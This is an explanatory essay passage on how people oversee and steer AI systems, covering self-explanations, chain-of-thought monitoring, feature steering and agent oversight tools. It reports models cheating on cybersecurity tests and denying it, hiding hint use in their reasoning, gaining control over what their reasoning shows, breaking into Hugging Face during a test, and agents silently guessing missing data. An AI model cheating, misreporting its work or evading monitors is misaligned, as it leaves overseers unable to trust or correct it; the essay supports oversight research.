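One answer is to alternate between changing the rule and collecting new data from players, as Balaguer and colleagues did. Their older models of the players became less accurate as the rule changed, which confirms that the problem is real and that new data helps. Koster and colleagues also tested their final rule on new people, so the evidence for its popularity doesn't come only from simulation. The AI Economist has much weaker evidence from people. An earlier version of the study included human volunteers, but Tacchetti and colleagues describe those results as "somewhat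 equivocal".

Balaguer and colleagues accept that repeated testing works only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people, which would rule out many experiments with real taxes. People may also deliberately change their behaviour if they know it will be used to train the next rule. For example, rich players could hold back their contributions for a few rounds to train the network to pay them more.

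### Minorities and the choice of options

A rule trained to win a majority of votes may neglect the minority. Koster and colleagues say this is less of a concern in their game because the players who start with less are the majority. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

This might work when a neglected group can hurt everyone else by withdrawing. In the results, the rule that neglected the richer player failed because that player could stop contributing. Many real minorities have no such power, so it might not be enough to protect them. Disabled people who depend on a benefit, for example, can't make a rule unpopular by withdrawing from it, so the rule would have to protect them from the start.

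Whoever chooses the options also has a large influence on the result. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues present this as a safeguard, since people keep some control by deciding which rules compete, but those people are the researchers. Balaguer and colleagues removed the rival rules from training, yet they still chose the game, the participants and the information the network received. Voting on objectives doesn't remove this influence either, because someone has to write the list.

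Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully, for example by lot, and using language models to help people discuss their disagreements. They argue that votes alone are a limited form of democracy because they leave out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. They also say that transparency makes social rules more legitimate, and large neural networks usually aren't transparent. Koster and colleagues left out the network's memory, which produced a rule that someone could roughly describe to ordinary people. This probably helps those people more than releasing the code, as Zheng and colleagues did.

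Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" and see their method as a way of finding ideas that elected representatives could adopt or refuse. This keeps the final decision with people, but if the representatives can only accept or reject a finished rule, they have little more than a fallback role. Similarly, players who liked the learned rule but thought it too harsh on people who contributed less than half had to vote for or against the whole rule. To change only that part, they would need to be able to propose a lower threshold, see what each player would have received under it in past rounds, and try it for ten more rounds before voting.

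## Can people question and steer large language models and the agents built on them?

Nobody explained the learned sharing rule to the players who voted on it, but a user can ask a large language model "Why did you do that?" and get a fluent answer within seconds. In TalkToAgent, language models answered questions about a separate policy that controlled pumps. Here the language model is the policy, so its answer is another of the policy's outputs and may not describe what produced the behaviour the user asked about. People can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, adjust the numbers inside the model, or edit the plan of an agent built on it.

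### Asking a model to explain itself

When a language model explains its answer, it writes the explanation one token at a time, like any other reply. It has learned from human text what a good reason for such an answer looks like. If someone showed the model a different model's answer and presented it as its own, it could explain that answer just as fluently.

Suppose a model picks the first of two job applicants and gives her experience as the reason. The user can test this explanation by swapping the applications in a new conversation. If the model again picks whoever comes first, the order mattered and the explanation left it out. The test needs to be repeated several times because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

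An explanation that omits the real cause could still help people predict the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

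With the explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The results varied with how the researchers had altered the question:

| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "Some", "most" or "all" changed | 82% | 84% |
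| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so people did worse than guessing when the new question reversed an assumption, even with an explanation. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for humans, but the overall gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

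Explanations that stated a criterion tested by the next question helped participants predict the model's answer. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap lunches, which helped a participant predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations misled participants with a plausible detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

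Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions people had answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time, so its gains are weak evidence of what people learn. The volunteers also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which might have helped them more than a single prepared explanation.

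Asking a model about its own behavior is least reliable when an honest answer would count against it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI found the cheating by checking records of the models' actions. It describes its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

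### How much the written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards because the model uses it to produce the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out the steps.

Researchers from several organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's chain of thought gives people a valuable chance to notice an intention to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might not last. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had described tests in which models often used a hint about the answer without mentioning it in their reasoning.

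Many users never see the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked companies' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out unless the developer asks for it. Summarizing is another step that can lose important information.

The reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties people rely on to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

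One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out the steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this with a separate estimate from a wider range of tasks. Without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a certain length of time, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

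If a model can do only a few minutes' worth of thinking without writing, a complicated plan should leave traces in its text. If it can do 40 minutes' worth, much more of its thinking can happen where nobody can read it. This doesn't mean that Astra is hiding anything. OpenAI says it did not intend the model to write out its reasoning less often, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

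Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this lack of control as reassuring. By September, AISI had found that Astra had more control over its reasoning than its predecessors, according to a post by the UK's AI minister quoted in The Stack. The December tests found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when explicitly told to, but still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

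AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. For a user, the text is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If an agent writes that it will estimate a price it couldn't find, the user learns something important, but an agent may also estimate the price without mentioning it.

### Finding a feature and turning it up

Some tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than its words. A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, patterns across many activations that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as sailing or legal language.

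A common way to find features is to train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds the list of activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is its strength (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and, in the standard version, the sum of the strengths. The penalty on strengths favours using only a few features to represent each piece of text.

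Suppose a layer has only two activations, b is zero, and there are three features: sailing (1, 0), weather (0.6, 0.8) and cooking (0, 1). The model reads a sentence and produces the activations (2.2, 1.6). Two combinations rebuild them exactly:

| Sailing | Weather | Cooking | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The autoencoder selects the first, so it represents the sentence as being about sailing and weather. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and an autoencoder may learn millions of features.

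The features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and proposes a label. On Neuronpedia, a public website, anyone can search for features in several open models, read the passages that activate them, and strengthen or weaken some features to see how the model's replies change.

To steer with a feature, the tool adds a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model is writing:

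new x = x + α × d

With α = 3, steering towards sailing changes the example from (2.2, 1.6) to (5.2, 1.6). The sailing and weather directions overlap, so this also raises the weather reading. If a later part of the network measures weather as 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, the reading rises from 2.6 to 4.4.

Strong steering can therefore change much more than the user wanted. In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and it mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. A very large α may make the text incoherent, while a small one may have no visible effect, as with the delivery robot's risk slider. Steering doesn't change the network's parameters, so the effect ends when the tool stops adding the direction.

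### Is it better than asking?

A user who wants a reply about sailing can also ask for one. *AxBench* (2025) compared the two approaches by giving models ordinary instructions and trying to work a chosen concept into the replies. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as natural text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them, such as for a reply about sailing that ignored the instruction, made the overall score zero.

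Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods.

Some of that gap came from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. They call this a partial rebuttal. Prompting beat fine-tuning in the original comparison, so coming close to LoRA doesn't show that steering with features works better than a well-written prompt. But the result does suggest that labels matter a great deal. If a feature has the wrong label, someone who turns it up may think steering has failed when the label is at fault.

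For most users, a prompt is also more convenient than adjusting features. It needs no access to the network's internals, and it can include exceptions, such as "mention sailing only if the customer asks about holidays". Features are more useful for investigating a model. If a feature labelled "flattery" is active while a model praises a business plan, a researcher can turn it down and see whether the praise disappears. This tests whether the feature contributes to the praise without relying on the model's explanation.

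Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, so that a user could ask what that model is representing without browsing thousands of features. The answering model is also a learned policy, so a user would need to check its answers in the same way, by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the answer implies.

### Editing the plan before an agent starts

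An agent takes actions as well as writing text, so the user needs to influence a long series of steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Microsoft Research for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The tool shows the user a plan they can edit before the agent does anything.

If a user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer use, the plan has one component search a research paper site for "computer-use" and another turn the results into a file. A user who knows that many relevant papers use a different term can add it before the search begins. The plan is written in ordinary sentences, and the agent works from the same text that the user edits. A program would allow more complicated instructions, but fewer people could read it.

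During the run, the user can pause the agent, change the remaining steps or take over its browser. The agent can also ask a question when it gets stuck. To determine which actions need the user's approval, developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For a click, a language model decides whether to ask for it. Afterwards, the user can save a plan based on the run, including any corrections, and use it for similar tasks.

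Mozannar and colleagues first tested the tool on 162 research questions, using language models to simulate users. The agent alone answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, including a plan a person had written for solving it, the agent answered 51.9 per cent correctly. It asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18 per cent. The result shows that a little expert advice can help a lot, but most people who give an agent a task don't already have a worked solution.

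Twelve people with some experience of agents then used the tool for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and generally found this easy, but three saw the agent leave out their changes. Four wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposed actions, and four wanted to change a completed step and continue from there.

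### What people missed

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) checked the results of the three tasks. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

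These people had plenty of control, since they could edit the plan, pause the agent and take over, but they lacked a quick way to find out what had gone wrong. The agent's record of its steps was long and repetitive, and several people checked only the final answer.

The researchers next tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that approach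 easy to see.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record, with links between them. Twelve new people judged eight results each, half with this display and half with the original one:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong result correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

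The improvement in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The two extra correct judgements were on correct results that people had rejected with the original display. So the new display made people more confident about the errors they missed, without helping them catch more.

The green ticks may be partly to blame, because researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own record, so requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got ticks. The study was small, and many participants checked answers by doing the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit for people in more of a hurry. Participants also couldn't question or redirect the agent. Three wanted to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

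### Going back to an earlier step

AGDebugger, a 2025 research tool, lets developers of agent teams return to an earlier message between agents, edit it and run the team again from that point. Those four Magentic-UI users wanted this ability. In the aquarium task, someone could go back to the step where the agent estimated the ticket price and tell it to look on the official website.

This is a what-if query about a whole run. As with corrections to robots, a second attempt may succeed by chance, so the developer also needs to rerun the original message several times.

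Rewinding the conversation also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or buying a ticket. The approvals that some users found tedious are most valuable for these actions.

| Control | What the user can change | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting | Whether an action happens | That action |
| Editing the plan | Goals, methods and sources | The run, if the agent follows the plan |
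| Pausing and redirecting | The remaining steps | The rest of the run |
| Rewinding and editing | An earlier message | Everything after that message |
| Saving a corrected plan | The starting point for similar tasks | Later runs that use the plan |

Users who can only approve or reject are limited to a fallback role. None of these controls changes the language model itself, so an agent that estimates missing prices will probably do it again in the next task unless the user's plan forbids it.

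### When an agent takes thousands of steps

On three of its four sets of test tasks, Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps, and none was longer than nine. Many agents now work for much longer. If an agent took 5,000 actions under a nine-step plan, each step of the plan would cover more than 500 actions on average. The user could still set the direction but would have agreed to very little of what the agent did. Reading the record at five seconds per action would take about seven hours.

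Rewinding can still work if the user can find the mistake. Suppose the tool saves the state after every step, and the user can tell from any saved state whether the run has already gone wrong. They can check the middle state, discard the half without the first error and repeat, which takes at most 13 checks for 5,000 steps. This works for a program that stops passing its tests, but less well for an estimated ticket price, because it looks like any other number in later states. If the mistake was at step 400, the agent also has to redo 4,600 steps and may make new mistakes.

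AISI describes using one leading model to review another's actions and reasoning as typical. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face during a test, one researcher said that people cannot realistically monitor so much activity without more AI, Axios reports. A reviewing model can check every step, but the user then relies on a second policy to decide what deserves attention. If the reviewing model doesn't flag the estimated price, the user has no more reason to look for it than before.

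A list of assumptions might stay easier to check than a list of steps as tasks get longer, because a longer task doesn't necessarily involve many more choices that matter to the user. A family planning a trip to the aquarium needs to know that the agent assumed they live outside the state and guessed the price of a child's ticket, but they don't need to read every click. If the agent listed both assumptions, the family could correct them in a minute and the agent could redo the calculation. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people had to write those lists. An agent would have to recognise its own assumptions to write them itself.
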